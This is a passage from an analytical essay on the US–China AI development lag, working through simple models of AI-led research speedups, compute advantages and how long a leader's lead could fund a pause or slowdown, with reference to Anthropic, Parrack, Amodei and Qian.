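years to the follower's lag, with $k_L$ and $k_F$ as before. If $k_L=5$, $k_F=3$ and $g=3$, then $a=2$ raises the yearly addition from about 3 months to nearly 7. If the new methods do leak, they raise the catch-up rate instead, and the follower may not fall further behind at all. AI-run research therefore lengthens the lag only to the extent that leaders can keep its results secret.

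The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, but that the pace of its progress had not doubled on a sustained basis. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

The two findings are compatible. If a research programme is a fixed set of tasks done one after another, and AI cuts the time for 26% of the work to zero, the programme runs $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half of the time. AI could help more than this if it runs experiments that people would not have had time for, or less if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

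Running more experiments takes more chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought puts the American compute advantage at 9 to 1. He argues that it increasingly becomes an advantage in speed as AI improves, because more compute allows more AI researchers and more experiments to run at once. A follower with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers, and weaker ones if it has a weaker model.

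Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US can't. If China did, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the 9 to 1 ratio would be a poor guide to which developer has more AI researchers.

A growing lag would be evidence for Parrack's mechanism if the compute gap and access to the leaders' models had stayed the same. Nobody has observed a lag growing under those conditions yet. Anthropic's figures measure how much research Claude leads at one company, and the large speedups that would leave followers behind are still a prediction.

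### Pauses and the size of the lead

If a leader stops and the follower keeps up its pace, the lag shrinks by one month for each month of the pause. A slowdown costs less. A leader that moves at a fraction $r$ of its former pace for $T$ months loses $(1-r)T$ months of progress, so a lead of $\ell$ months lasts

$$T = \frac{\ell}{1-r}$$

A 7-month lead would allow 7 months of complete rest, 14 months at half speed or 28 months at three quarters.

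Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants the second kind of restraint. He argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he expects progress to still seem fast. In a passage quoted by Qian, he says that this slowing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He thinks that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake American companies if those companies slowed by more than their lead, so he wants to make the lead as large as possible first.

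The formula for $T$ supports his basic point, but it assumes that the follower never slows down. In Gan's model the follower does slow down, and needs 12 months to close a 6-month lag. ChinaTalk's article adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up compute costs less progress than one might expect. Suppose a leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold. If it gives up half its compute once and then grows at the same rate as before, it loses

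$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(5 \times 3)} \approx 0.26\ \text{years}$$

or about three months. ChinaTalk's article concludes that restrictions of this kind would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Parrack also thinks that the US can afford to slow down, because he considers its real advantage to be compute and not a few months of research.

Zilan Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that larger was always better, so the time to slow down might never come. She thinks fear of losing to China keeps the question open, and that people justify that fear with supposed Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier.

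China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but extra power can't reduce $G$ without advanced chips to use it. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The few prominent returnees are therefore poor evidence of a large outflow, although even one experienced researcher could bring valuable knowledge to a follower.

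Qian is right that a limit without a number can't guide a decision. Amodei's rule could supply a number if he stated the smallest lead he would accept and how he would measure it. Measuring the lead is harder than choosing a minimum, because the true lag can be 13 months when the public lag is 7, and restrictions on chips and distillation may change the lag during a slowdown. Caution about the size of the lead is reasonable while that uncertainty lasts, but it doesn't justify a requirement that grows with every increase in the lead.

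An actual pause by the leaders would give evidence of how much followers depend on them, which ordinary lag measurements can't. If followers kept improving at the same rate for several months after the leaders stopped, their progress would have to come mostly from their own compute and methods. A slowdown soon after the pause began would mean they had been relying on the leaders. The test would work only if the leaders paused development itself, and it would have to count models they had finished but not released, because followers could keep learning for months from any that reached the market during the pause.
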